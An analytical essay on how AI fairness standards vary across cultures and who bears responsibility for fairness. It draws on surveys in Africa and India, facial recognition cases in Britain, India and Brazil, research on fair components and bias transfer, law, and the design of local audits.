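Race and gender, the focus of most Western fairness research, were not among the top five. A separate group of 57 experts also put literacy, location and national income in their top five, along with language and race. Asiedu and colleagues note that most Africans are more likely to identify by nationality and ethnicity than by race.

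Participants expected colonial history, more often than any other item, to make a tool work worse for them. But when asked directly about a link between AI and colonialism, only 9 percent saw a definite one, 36 percent thought there might be one and 55 percent saw none. Of the experts interviewed, 57 percent said that colonial history affects how former colonies use AI. The experts could explain their answers at length, which may account for some of the gap.

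Everyone in the larger survey had finished secondary school, could read English very well and had heard of AI, so the survey left out the people most likely to suffer from a tool that assumes literacy. The researchers also wrote the list in advance, so the survey can't show which items people would have named themselves. It still gives a buyer in Accra or Kigali a reason to ask vendors for results broken down by education and location, though few are likely to have them.

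### Different facts or different principles

Critics of Western fairness tests often make two claims together. The *different-facts claim* is that everyone can share a principle, such as not disadvantaging people because of their birth, but applying it requires local knowledge, such as of race in the United States and caste in India. The *different-principles claim* is that societies disagree about what fairness requires, even when they agree on the facts.

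If only the facts differ, an Indian buyer can keep BBQ's method, replace its groups and stereotypes, and challenge a vendor's score using principles the vendor already accepts. If the principles differ, a vendor could add every Indian group to the test and still measure the wrong thing.

BharatBBQ mostly supports the different-facts claim. Most of the stereotypes in BBQ also exist in India, so of the 200 American templates in the eight categories the two tests share, BharatBBQ kept 164 unchanged, adapted 20 and removed 16. Its new caste templates are based on the same objection, that it's wrong to judge people by a stereotype about their group. But every item in a BBQ-style test treats stereotyping as the thing to avoid, so adapting it could reveal new targets of stereotyping but not a society with a different idea of fairness.

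India's quotas are better evidence for the claim that principles of fairness differ between countries. The constitution allows the state to reserve university places and public jobs for groups that include Dalits and Adivasis, a policy called *reservations* in India. Nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought it up as a model for fair algorithms. In the United States, the Supreme Court banned racial quotas in university admissions in 1978 and most other uses of race in admissions in 2023.

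Suppose 1,000 people, 200 of them Dalits, apply for 100 university places. Software that applies one cut-off to everybody's marks admits 6 Dalits and 94 others. A second version that guarantees Dalits 15 places admits 15 Dalits and 85 others. Two testers could agree on every fact about the applicants and still disagree about which version is fair. One who thinks fairness means ignoring group membership would pass the first version and fail the second, while one who thinks it means repairing past exclusion might do the reverse.

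Americans and Indians have both argued among themselves for decades about what fairness requires here, so the disagreement is not simply between India and the West. Each side of the argument usually claims to be protecting people from disadvantage by birth, but they differ over whether a remedy may take birth into account. The UN's 1965 convention against racial discrimination, which India and the United States have both joined, allows temporary special measures for disadvantaged groups.

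Psychologists have looked for deeper differences by watching how children share things. In 2015, Blake and colleagues published a study of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Children in all seven countries came to reject getting less than another child, but only in some countries did they also reject getting more. Sambasivan and colleagues, who cite the study, describe this second pattern as mainly Western, although Blake and colleagues found it in Uganda as well as Canada and the United States. Another study found that children from a partly hunter-gatherer African society shared rewards more equally than children from two other cultures and paid less attention to merit. So people in different cultures do seem to weigh equality and merit differently. But we can't learn much about whether it's acceptable to exclude someone by caste from watching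 children divide rewards.

The deepest disagreement about principle in this evidence is among Indians. Traditional defenders of caste reject the shared principle, because they assign duties and rank by birth. But India's constitution prohibits caste discrimination by the state and abolishes untouchability, and Dalit movements have opposed the hierarchy for generations.

On the whole, the evidence supports the different-facts claim for the basic rule against disadvantage by birth, and the different-principles claim for questions such as when to use quotas or how much merit should count. Evidence of disagreement can't show who is right, though, and there are three main positions on that question.

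### Universalism, relativism and pluralism

A *universalist* holds that some standards of fairness apply to everyone, whether or not their community agrees. Universalists often appeal to human rights, partly because these protect people from their own governments and neighbours. The 1965 convention against racial discrimination covers discrimination based on "descent", a word India's delegation proposed. In 2002 the UN committee that monitors the convention said this includes caste, although the Indian government disagrees. A Dalit applicant can therefore appeal to a standard that most of the world's governments have accepted, without waiting for a local majority to change its mind.

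Critics object that Western governments have often presented their own customs as universal, including during colonial rule. A universalist can reply that this misused the idea, and that people outside the West helped write the rights in question. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in the draft of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, said he had taken liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not the French Revolution. A more practical problem is that human rights law is too general to settle whether a system should meet equalised odds or demographic parity, so two universalists could still test it in incompatible ways.

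A *relativist* holds that a standard can be right or wrong only by the norms of a particular culture. The UbuntuGuard researchers, whose African safety test showed large gaps between languages, wrote that safety is "inherently culturally relative". This can be read as the well-supported point that what harms people depends on where they are, as with the advice about taking e-cigarettes to Singapore. A universalist can accept that, because the underlying standard of not getting people into trouble is the same everywhere. Full relativism would mean that no standard from outside a culture can show that the culture is unfair.

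The best argument for full relativism, that nobody can judge a culture from a neutral standpoint, supports humility more than relativism. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned the UN against basing a declaration of rights only on Western values, when European states still ruled much of Africa and Asia. That history gives outsiders good reason to doubt their own judgement. But if all standards are relative, then so is the rule that outsiders shouldn't impose theirs, and a culture that believes in imposing its values does nothing wrong by its own standards. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection in 1972. The association adopted a declaration in support of human rights in 1999.

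A *pluralist* holds that several standards of fairness can be legitimate, provided that they all respect a shared minimum. For example, India may use quotas and another country may refuse them, but neither may bar people from renting a home because of their caste. Sambasivan and colleagues seem close to this view when they call for global approaches to fairness that leave room for local principles. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) also seem close to it. Their paper, *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, calls for evaluations that reflect the values of different groups. They give the example of a teaching tool whose evaluators rewarded individual achievement, although the Indian villages where it was used valued group work.

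Pluralism leaves open who sets the minimum requirements. A short list may allow serious injustice, while a long one makes pluralism hard to distinguish from universalism. In practice the two often converge. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, applies one convention but leaves governments a "margin of appreciation" in how they carry it out. A pluralist can accept this and still hold that, above the minimum, there may be no single best answer for everyone.

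### Relational ethics and decolonial AI

Some scholars think this debate starts in the wrong place because it treats fairness as a rule for dividing things between separate individuals. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi draws on *ubuntu*, a southern African tradition often summarised as "a person is a person through other persons". He argues that Western thought made rationality the mark of a full human being, that colonisers used this to deny the humanity of the people they ruled, and that AI continues this way of thinking. If people become persons through their relationships, a system that shuts one group out of work or credit damages everyone's humanity, including that of the people who profit from it. Mhlambi offers this as a basis for human rights, so it isn't a form of relativism.

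In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), Abeba Birhane makes the related argument that designers should begin with the people a system is most likely to harm, because those people notice problems that others can ignore. She also wants designers to understand why a pattern exists before using it for prediction. If Dalit applicants default more often, for example, a lender should ask whether they pay higher interest. Birhane thinks fairness itself keeps changing, because societies and their ideas of harm do. On that view, a certificate of fairness is at best provisional, even where it was issued.

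In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac focus on power, arguing that the AI industry repeats colonial patterns when it sends poorly paid data work to former colonies or tests systems on people with little legal protection. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before it became notorious for its work in the West. Their remedies include "reverse tutelage", in which the powerful learn from those at the margins instead of only teaching them. By this standard, a vendor that hires Kenyans to label data but gives them no say over what counts as harm has not made its test fairer to Kenyans, regardless of how systems score on it.

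These approaches explain things that error rates leave out, such as who profits from a system and who can refuse it. They are less helpful to a buyer who must soon choose between two products. The survey in five African countries is also a problem for the decolonial approach, because most participants saw no link between AI and colonialism. A decolonial scholar can reply that people may suffer from an arrangement without knowing its history. That is often true, but it means trusting an expert's analysis over what local people say, and critics accuse universalists of doing the same.

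### A panel that approves exclusion by caste

Suppose a housing company in an Indian city wants to use software that ranks possible tenants, and asks a panel of residents to review it. The software puts people with Dalit surnames at the bottom. Most of the panel approve, saying that neighbours get on better when they share customs.

The universalist answers that the panel's approval can't make the ranking fair, however well the panel knows the city, just as a vote of white residents couldn't have justified segregated housing in Alabama. If the panel replies that this is a foreign standard, the universalist can point to the Indian constitution.

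A relativist who identifies the culture with the panel has to accept the ranking. Most relativists would probably say that the panel doesn't represent the whole culture, which also includes Dalits and a long tradition of opposition to caste. This is a better answer, but the relativist then has to explain why the dissenters' view should prevail. If the reason is that the dissenters are the ones who can't rent a home, that is a moral reason that doesn't depend on what the majority believes.

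For a pluralist, the ranking falls below the minimum, but the panel could still decide other questions, such as whether the company should hide surnames from landlords or set aside some homes for Dalit families. Birhane's approach leads to a similar verdict, because the company should have begun by asking Dalit tenants. Appealing to community is riskier, because the panel also claims to protect good relations between neighbours. Mhlambi would presumably reply that a community that excludes people because of their birth has misunderstood what makes them persons.

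Sambasivan and colleagues point out that for Ambedkar and Periyar, both leading opponents of caste, colonialism in India began long before the British. On that view, transferring control of a system from a foreign company to Indians of privileged caste doesn't by itself decolonise it, though a decolonial critic might distrust the foreign vendor more than the panel.

Marriage is a harder case. In a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 30,000 Indian adults, published in 2021, more than six in ten said it was very important to stop people in their community from marrying into other castes. *Sima AIunty* (2026) describes an audit in which language models judged possible matches while playing the role of someone of a given caste from a traditional family. Differences by caste persisted even when the researchers told the models to ignore caste. Few universalists would forbid a person to prefer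 a spouse of the same caste, but they can still object to software that ranks people by caste unasked, because it turns a common private preference into a rule for everyone who uses a matchmaking site.

### A state that calls criticism harmful

Suppose a government requires chatbots to pass a national safety test that counts criticism of the government as harmful. This is plausible, since China's 2023 rules for generative AI ban content that incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image. If the test contains 100 requests for help criticising officials, a chatbot that refuses them all scores 100 percent for safety on those requests. A tester elsewhere might give the same chatbot zero for refusing legitimate requests.

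The universalist appeals to freedom of expression. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights lets states restrict speech when necessary for purposes such as national security or public order, but the committee that monitors it says people may legitimately criticize even heads of state. The government may answer that it knows better than a committee in Geneva what would cause unrest.

That answer is somewhat persuasive in places with recent mass violence. Rwanda punishes "genocide ideology", and few people would want a chatbot there to produce the kind of propaganda that preceded the killings of 1994. But human rights groups have accused the government of using the law against its critics. A test can distinguish incitement from criticism by including some requests for incitement against an ethnic group and others for criticism of a minister. A government that insists on a single category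 for both makes its motive look suspect.

Relativism is harder to defend here than in the housing case. A relativist would say that the state's definition isn't necessarily the culture's, which is surely right. But people usually show what their culture accepts by talking and arguing, and the state has made that dangerous, so nobody can tell whether citizens who stay silent agree with its definition.

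This gives the pluralist a reason to make freedom to criticise the rules part of the shared minimum. Differences in local rules deserve respect partly because local people have worked out those rules for themselves, and they can't do that if criticism is forbidden. Countries could still draw the line around insults, blasphemy or hate speech in different places. A government could reject this argument by denying that its authority depends on what people think, but then it could no longer defend its test as an expression of local values.

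The relational and decolonial approaches also give grounds for criticizing the state, since they focus on who holds power and who is harmed. But a government can also use their language to describe foreign criticism as colonial, and it may be right about some of the critics. It's therefore worth checking whether people inside the country make the same criticism and what happens to them when they do.

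### Who speaks for a place

In both cases, someone claims to speak for local people, and other people are harmed as a result. Ambedkar distrusted such claims because Dalits had suffered most under the rule of their own neighbours. In 1948 he told the assembly drafting India's constitution that the village was "a sink of localism".

The composition of a panel can decide its result. Dalits make up about 17 percent of India's population, according to Sambasivan and colleagues, so a representative panel of 12 would have about two. If those two objected to caste exclusion and the other ten approved of it, the panel would approve it by ten votes to two. A buyer who saw only "83 percent approval" would not know that both Dalit members had objected. Reporting the votes by group is a small change that would show this.

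Participants in the African survey ranked sexual orientation among the items least likely to affect how an AI tool worked. Asiedu and colleagues note that 32 African countries criminalise homosexuality, so some gay participants may have been afraid to say what they thought, and others may never have considered the question. Test developers who used such a ranking to choose their groups would leave out people who have good reason to stay hidden.

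Even Indian test developers differ on which groups to include. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), an open framework for testing models, describes its bias module as covering tribal communities and urban or rural identity, but it doesn't list sexual orientation. Tomar and colleagues include sexual orientation but neither of the other two categories.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate wants Dalit and Bahujan scholars and organisations to help design tests for caste bias (*Bahujan*, "the many", is a collective term for the marginalised castes). This follows from both universalism and Birhane's approach, and a pluralist has every reason to agree. Dalits disagree among themselves too, and a spokesperson with a university post may know little about a sewage worker's life. But the people a system could exclude are the least likely to overlook the exclusion, so a test designed without them is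 weak evidence that the system treats them fairly, wherever the test's authors come from.

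## What a vendor can promise and what the deployer changes

A vendor can vouch only for what it controls, mainly the model, the training data and the default settings. This is true even if it tests its software honestly and agrees with the buyer on which groups to compare and what counts as fair. The deployer chooses the threshold, the cameras, the watchlist and the staff, decides how people can appeal, and usually decides when to install a new version. Any of these choices can make a system unfair without making the vendor's claim false. The table gives examples from face recognition.

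| What the deployer decides | What the vendor may truthfully claim | How the decision can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The latest release has similar error rates for all groups | The deployer still runs an old release |
| Threshold | False matches are equally rare at the default setting | A lower setting multiplies them for some groups |
| Cameras and stored photographs | Error rates are equal on good portraits | Dim or blurred pictures cause more errors for darker faces |
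| Watchlist | Each comparison is equally reliable | One group fills most of the list, so its members attract more false alarms |
| Whom to scan | Everyone scanned runs the same risk | Officers scan one group more often |
| Staff | The software only suggests candidates | Officers treat a suggestion as proof |
| Appeals | Errors are equally rare for all groups | Only people with papers or a lawyer can get an error corrected |

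### The face search used by British police

British police forces search about 19 million custody photographs, usually to identify someone in CCTV footage. They run around 25,000 searches a month with software from the German company Cognitec, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The country's measurement institute tested the software for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025.

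The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mainly actors and extras, and about 180,000 police photographs divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,513 searches, the collection included another photograph of the volunteer, and the testers counted how often the software found it. In another 3,914 searches, the collection had no other photograph of the volunteer, so any match above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the percentage of searches with each result.

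| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, White people | False positives, Asian people | False positives, Black people | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and it did almost equally well for every group. Cognitec could truthfully have advertised that result, but it doesn't cover searches for people who aren't in the database.

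The size of the bias also depends on whether one reports it as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people is well over 100 times the rate for White people, although the White rate is too small to measure precisely. At 0.70, it is only about four times as high, but the difference has grown from 5 percentage points to 39. The difference is probably the better measure of harm, because it determines how many extra wrong names the police receive.

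Police chiefs learned of the bias from an earlier review in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Some of the lost leads must have been correct, because even with the test's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses the right person in about 7 of every 100 searches. Wilding and Boffey don't report how many of the lost leads were correct, and the decision can't be judged without that figure.

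The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office said that at the operational setting, the software returns the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

Cognitec replied that the police were using an old product, version 5.5, which it released in 2020. The current version was 5.9. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the company's NIST results had improved. For the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, false matches fell from 1.9 percent with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5 percent with one from 2024. But neither version 5.5 nor version 5.9 includes the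 2024 algorithm, so a buyer who looked up Cognitec's latest NIST result would have seen figures for software the British police didn't have.

The Home Office has bought a replacement, which it says "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". That promise, too, depends on the police choosing those settings. Although Britain is a rich country with its own measurement institute, its police had been using the earlier version for about four years before the public saw error rates by group.

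### After the software suggests a match

The police defended the lower threshold by saying that trained people check every match. In January 2026 Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary that Thames Valley Police were investigating in a city he had never visited. The software had matched him with a man in CCTV footage, and Thames Valley Police said the investigating officers had compared the pictures themselves and agreed with the match. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the suspect was clean-shaven and looked ten years younger. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021 and kept his photograph.

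In another case, *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had arrested although he was 32nd on the software's list of possible matches. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian story, reports that in November 2026 police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead and not evidence.

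Officers also decide whom to check. In 2025, 24 percent of the people whose faces South Wales officers chose to scan with a phone were from ethnic minorities, compared with 7 percent of the local population and 11 percent of people arrested. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) and cover only 271 scans. At those rates, a member of an ethnic minority was about four times as likely as a white person to be scanned. Even software with identical error rates for everyone would have produced about four times as many false matches per head among minorities as among white people.

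Poor photographs can undermine a vendor's accuracy claim as well. Scotland's biometrics commissioner found that many custody photographs were too poor for reliable matching, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* links this to the low match rate there.

In a London supermarket, facial recognition software flagged one customer, and staff threw out another, Warren Rajah. The software seems to have made no error, and both the shop and the vendor, Facewatch, blamed human error. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to confirm that he wasn't on the watchlist. Few people could clear their names that way in a country where most have no passport.

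### Policing and food rations in India

In January 2018 the Delhi High Court told the city's police to use face recognition to find missing children. Carnegie Endowment (2020) noted that the police had since used it for other purposes. The police told the court in 2018 that the software, from the Indian company Innefu, was about 2 percent accurate at finding missing children. A year later the ministry for women and children put the figure below 1 percent and said the software couldn't tell boys from girls. In March 2020 the home minister nevertheless told parliament that face recognition had identified more than 1,100 people who took part in that year's Delhi riots.

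Delhi Police treat a similarity score above 80 percent as a positive match, according to records that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained in 2022. The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology* found no explanation for the figure. The police call a lower score a "false positive", but they may still pursue the person if they find other evidence, so the threshold doesn't rule anyone out. A vendor's false positive rate at 80 percent would therefore understate how many innocent people the police might investigate.

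Nobody can work out Delhi's error rate from the British table either, because each product has its own scoring scale. Deccan Herald's *80% accuracy in facial recognition database is a positive match* reports that the police say they investigate further before taking legal action on a high score. They don't seem to have published error rates by sex, region or religion.

In welfare, the more harmful error is failing to recognise the right person. Since July 2025 India's government has required childcare centres to use an app to check the faces of pregnant women and mothers who collect food rations. Workers have told Indian newspapers that the app fails on cheap phones and weak connections and sometimes rejects women whose identity photographs are old. By these accounts, some women have gone home without food. The reports don't show how often this happens, and the ministry doesn't appear to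 have published failure rates by group.

The British test shows why one vendor result can't cover both police searches and ration checks. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, so that was the fairest setting for people at risk of wrongful arrest. But at that threshold the software failed to find 2 percent of Asian people, 9 percent of White people and 13 percent of Black people. A ration office with the same error rates would turn away about one in eight eligible people from the group with the most errors. Its actual figures would differ, because a ration check compares two photographs instead of searching a database, but a higher threshold that protects suspects would still cause more eligible families to be refused food.

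### Alerts and wrongful stops in Brazil

Police cameras at a four-day street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, captured about 1.3 million faces in 2019 and raised 903 alerts. Pablo Nunes of the research centre CESeC reported that the alerts led to 18 served warrants and 15 arrests. A vendor could truthfully say that more than 99.9 percent of the faces caused no alert, even though more than 96 percent of the alerts led to no served warrant or arrest. Some of those alerts may have been correct, since police can lose a person in a crowd.

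In other cases, police acted on false matches. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2019, officers detained a woman in Copacabana because the system had confused her with a wanted murderer. The murderer was already in prison, so an up-to-date watchlist would have prevented the mistake even with poor software. In a trial at Rio's Maracanã stadium that year, seven of the eleven people police detained had been misidentified, according to CESeC. In April 2024, police in Aracaju led a football fan, João Antônio Trindade Bastos, out of a packed stadium after a false match. The state governor suspended the system after Bastos described the experience online.

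A 2025 study by CESeC and the federal public defender's office counted 24 failures of this kind since 2019, but it could count only those that became public. The authorities in these cases seem to have learned about errors mainly from the people who suffered them. None of them appears to have published error rates by race for its own cameras before switching them on.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

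Many deployers combine several systems. A ration office might use one vendor's system to check a woman's face and another's to check her income record, and both vendors might have good evidence that their products are fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that a system built from fair parts can still be unfair.

They mostly use a standard called *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of each outcome. Their first theorem covers two systems that compete for the same person, such as two advertisers who want the same space on a web page. For any two tasks in which people differ at all, some pairs of systems are each fair alone but unfair when they compete, whatever rule decides the winner.

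The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose Ana and Bea are equally qualified for a job, and a recruiter bids to show each of them an advertisement with a probability of 0.8. Ana has just had a baby, so a shop selling household goods bids for her attention with a probability of 0.75, and for Bea's with a probability of 0.25. Each advertiser is fair by its own standard, because the women are alike as job candidates but not as customers. If the shop always outbids the recruiter, the chances of seeing the job advertisement are:

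Ana: (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 0.2

Bea: (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.6

Bea is three times as likely to learn about the job, although the recruiter treated them identically. An audit of the recruiter's software would find nothing wrong. The recruiter might not know which women are mothers, and in some places couldn't legally ask.

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose an advertiser by lottery and only then let it decide whether to bid. With equal odds in the lottery, each woman would see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.4. However, the advertising space would stay empty more often.

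Group measures can fail in a similar way. In another of their examples, everyone in group B has a 75 percent chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 50 percent chance and the other half is certain to be accepted. Both groups average 75 percent. If everyone applies twice, 93.75 percent of B but 87.5 percent of A are accepted at least once. Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as partly a technicality, because applying twice narrowed the gaps between individuals' chances and widened none.

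The ration office has the opposite problem, because a woman must pass both checks. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 100 of every 1,000 eligible women in each group. If both checks reject the same 100 women in group A but two separate sets of 100 in group B, 100 women lose their rations in A and 200 in B. Neither vendor could have detected this difference, because it depends on how the two checks' errors overlap.

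The theorems show that a system built from fair components can be unfair, but not how often this happens. Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair on their own can form a fair system, so a bad result for one component doesn't prove that the whole system is unfair.

### Whether a fair base model stays fair

Deployers often buy a general language model and train it further on their own data, which is called *fine-tuning*. Vendors would like to remove bias once, in the base model, and have every later application benefit. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether this works. They reduced the bias in a base model in several ways, then fine-tuned it for two tasks: guessing people's occupations from online biographies and recognising toxic comments.

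Reducing bias in the base model before fine-tuning did little to make the finished classifiers less discriminatory. The fine-tuning data explained the remaining differences between groups better than the base model's bias did. But the base model still mattered, because simply changing how often groups appeared in the fine-tuning data didn't remove the bias either. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) similarly found that correcting a model before fine-tuning had limited effect on later harms.

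An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), was more encouraging. Researchers fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks with an explicit penalty for bias, and some of the reduction in bias remained after they fine-tuned it again for a new task without the penalty. This may have worked because the first round corrected the model's behaviour on tasks as well as its internal associations. All of these experiments used small models by today's standards, and many deployers now write instructions for a model instead of fine-tuning it. The results still give a buyer good reason to test the finished application rather than rely on a bias score for the base model.

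### What the law asks of each side

In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had broken equality and other laws by using live face recognition. The police had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the details secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that the police could not delegate their duty. A Buenos Aires court that took the same view would have rejected the city's argument that it held only a licence.

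Choudhury's claim for damages is likewise against the police, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. The British government plans a law on police face recognition with an independent oversight body (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in more detail. It treats many uses in policing, credit and welfare as high-risk. The main duties for such systems are:

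| Provider (usually the vendor) | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manage risks and test the system before sale | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Use data suited to the place and setting of intended use | Use suitable input data, where it controls them |
| State the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | Assign trained people to oversee the system |
| Monitor the system after sale and correct faults | Monitor its operation and report serious problems |
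| Complete a conformity assessment, in many cases by itself | Assess the effect on people's rights before first use, if it is a public body |

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, generally takes on the provider's duties. Changing a threshold within the range the instructions allow probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, so the provider's paperwork could remain valid even though the error rates had changed.

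These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare. They protect few buyers outside the EU. They apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, but generally not to a European company that sells a system only in Nairobi, unless people in the EU use the system's output.

India, Brazil and Kenya rely mostly on general laws. India's 2023 data protection act holds the organisation that decides how to use personal data responsible even when a contractor processes it, but the government can exempt state bodies. India's AI guidelines of November 2025 favoured existing laws and voluntary measures. Since April 2025, however, India has required makers of internet-connected CCTV cameras, foreign and domestic, to submit them to approved laboratories for security checks. The laboratories look for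 ways to hack a camera and don't test for unequal error rates, but the rule shows that a large buyer can make foreign vendors accept local tests.

Under Brazil's consumer code, importers are liable for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were at fault. This could help someone harmed by a consumer app, but probably not someone the police stop by mistake. Brazil's data protection law largely exempts public security. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill that would give separate duties to developers, distributors and deployers, and sent it to the lower house.

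Kenya's data protection act requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, and it can cover foreign companies that process data about people in Kenya. In 2021 the High Court ruled that the government had begun issuing biometric identity cards without this assessment and ordered it to carry one out. As in Britain, the judges placed the duty to check on the state that used the technology.

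### Putting the burden of proof on vendors

A health ministry with few engineers may be unable to meet such a duty alone. Nafuka's *The Safety Illusion* proposes a "Minimum Viable Audit" for southern Africa, under which ministries would demand safety certificates from AI vendors. This would shift the burden of proof from the ministry to the vendor, which would have to show that its product is safe there. Nafuka worries that models trained on British or American clinical data will misjudge local diseases, misread local doctors' shorthand, or recommend intensive care where there is none. The proposal is a conference abstract, so it is more an idea than a tested method.

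The case for holding the vendor responsible for fairness testing is strong where the vendor knows things the buyer doesn't. Only the vendor can easily inspect the training data or compare versions, and it can spread the cost of a test over many customers. It also profits from the sale, and it has little reason to look for failures abroad if it pays nothing for them.

One objection is that vendors may leave. Suppose a proper test costs $200,000 and a ministry's contract would earn the vendor $100,000. The vendor will decline, and patients may end up with a worse product or none. Medical devices offer some precedent. After the EU tightened its rules in 2021, manufacturers began withdrawing some products, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to prevent shortages. Southern African countries have far less buying power than the EU. Four of them could share one certificate and cut the cost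 to $50,000 each, but then three would be relying on a test done in another country. That might be reasonable for neighbours with similar diseases and hospitals, if someone checked that those similarities were the relevant ones.

The other objection is that vendors may stay and issue empty certificates. A vendor that chooses its own test will tend to choose one it can pass, and an outside certifier may check the wrong thing. For years a respected German certifier approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The certifier had reviewed the company's procedures and records but hadn't tested the implants.

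A vendor also can't certify what it doesn't control, such as whether a particular clinic will have electricity or whether a nurse will question bad advice. It can show that its model reads a sample of Zambian clinical notes correctly, but only if a hospital supplies the notes. A ministry could therefore reasonably ask the vendor to certify a named version of the model, at stated settings, for named groups and uses, and to disclose the results for each group. The certificate should lapse if the version, settings, groups or uses change, including when the ministry itself lowers a threshold. The ministry would remain responsible for its own staff, equipment and appeals, and would have to pay to check them even if the vendor paid for everything else.

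## What a local audit needs

A *local audit* tests a system on the people, languages and conditions of the place where it will be used. The people who commission the audit can act on the result. Suppose a county health service in Kenya wants software that reads text messages from pregnant women and passes urgent ones to a nurse. The vendor has good test results in English, but most of the women will write in other languages.

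### Before collecting any data

The health service should first write down what the software will decide and who could be harmed. If the software misses an urgent message, a woman may bleed at home while she waits for an answer. If it marks too many ordinary messages as urgent, nurses may ignore its alerts.

Before it sees any results, the service should also set the highest error rates it will accept, because it will be tempted to relax the limits once it has spent the money. The right limits depend on the use. In a 2025 pilot in Singapore, 17 organisations that use AI worked with 16 testing specialists and found that acceptable error rates differ sharply between clinical tools and customer service chatbots. Dias describes the pilot in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups.

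Next, the service has to choose which groups to compare and which harms to look for, with help from the people affected. The women might care less about ethnicity than about whether the software correctly interprets Sheng, or a message that a neighbour typed for someone who can't write. When the Indian organisation Tattle adapted safety tests from MLCommons, it brought together Hindi speakers, including social workers, journalists and members of affected communities. They wrote or adapted about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sexual crimes, and found gaps in the original list of harms. Dias notes that such work requires informed consent and psychological support for people who handle distressing material.

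The auditors then need access to the system as the service will run it, with the same version, threshold, instructions and filters. A test of the underlying model alone would miss any fault that these settings introduce. The best time to ask for access is before signing the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract should also allow the service to publish the audit's results, and require the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

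### Collecting and labelling local messages

Real messages are the best test material, but they contain intimate medical details. The service should ask women for permission and tell them who will read the messages and that refusing won't affect their care. Women who share a phone with a husband may be more likely to refuse, so the sample could leave out the women whose messages the software handles worst. Volunteers can fill some of the gap by writing what they would send in a given situation, though invented messages are probably clearer than real ones.

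Translating English messages is a poor substitute for collecting messages written in local languages. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. In some local languages, the words for "waters have broken" literally mean "thrown away water", so a system that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

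At least two native speakers who know about maternity care should label each message independently, and the auditors should keep every label, not just the majority view. Otherwise labelling errors will look like software errors. Suppose 2 percent of the English messages labelled "urgent" are not really urgent, compared with 10 percent of those in Luo. Even perfect software will then seem to miss 2 percent of urgent messages in English and 10 percent in Luo.

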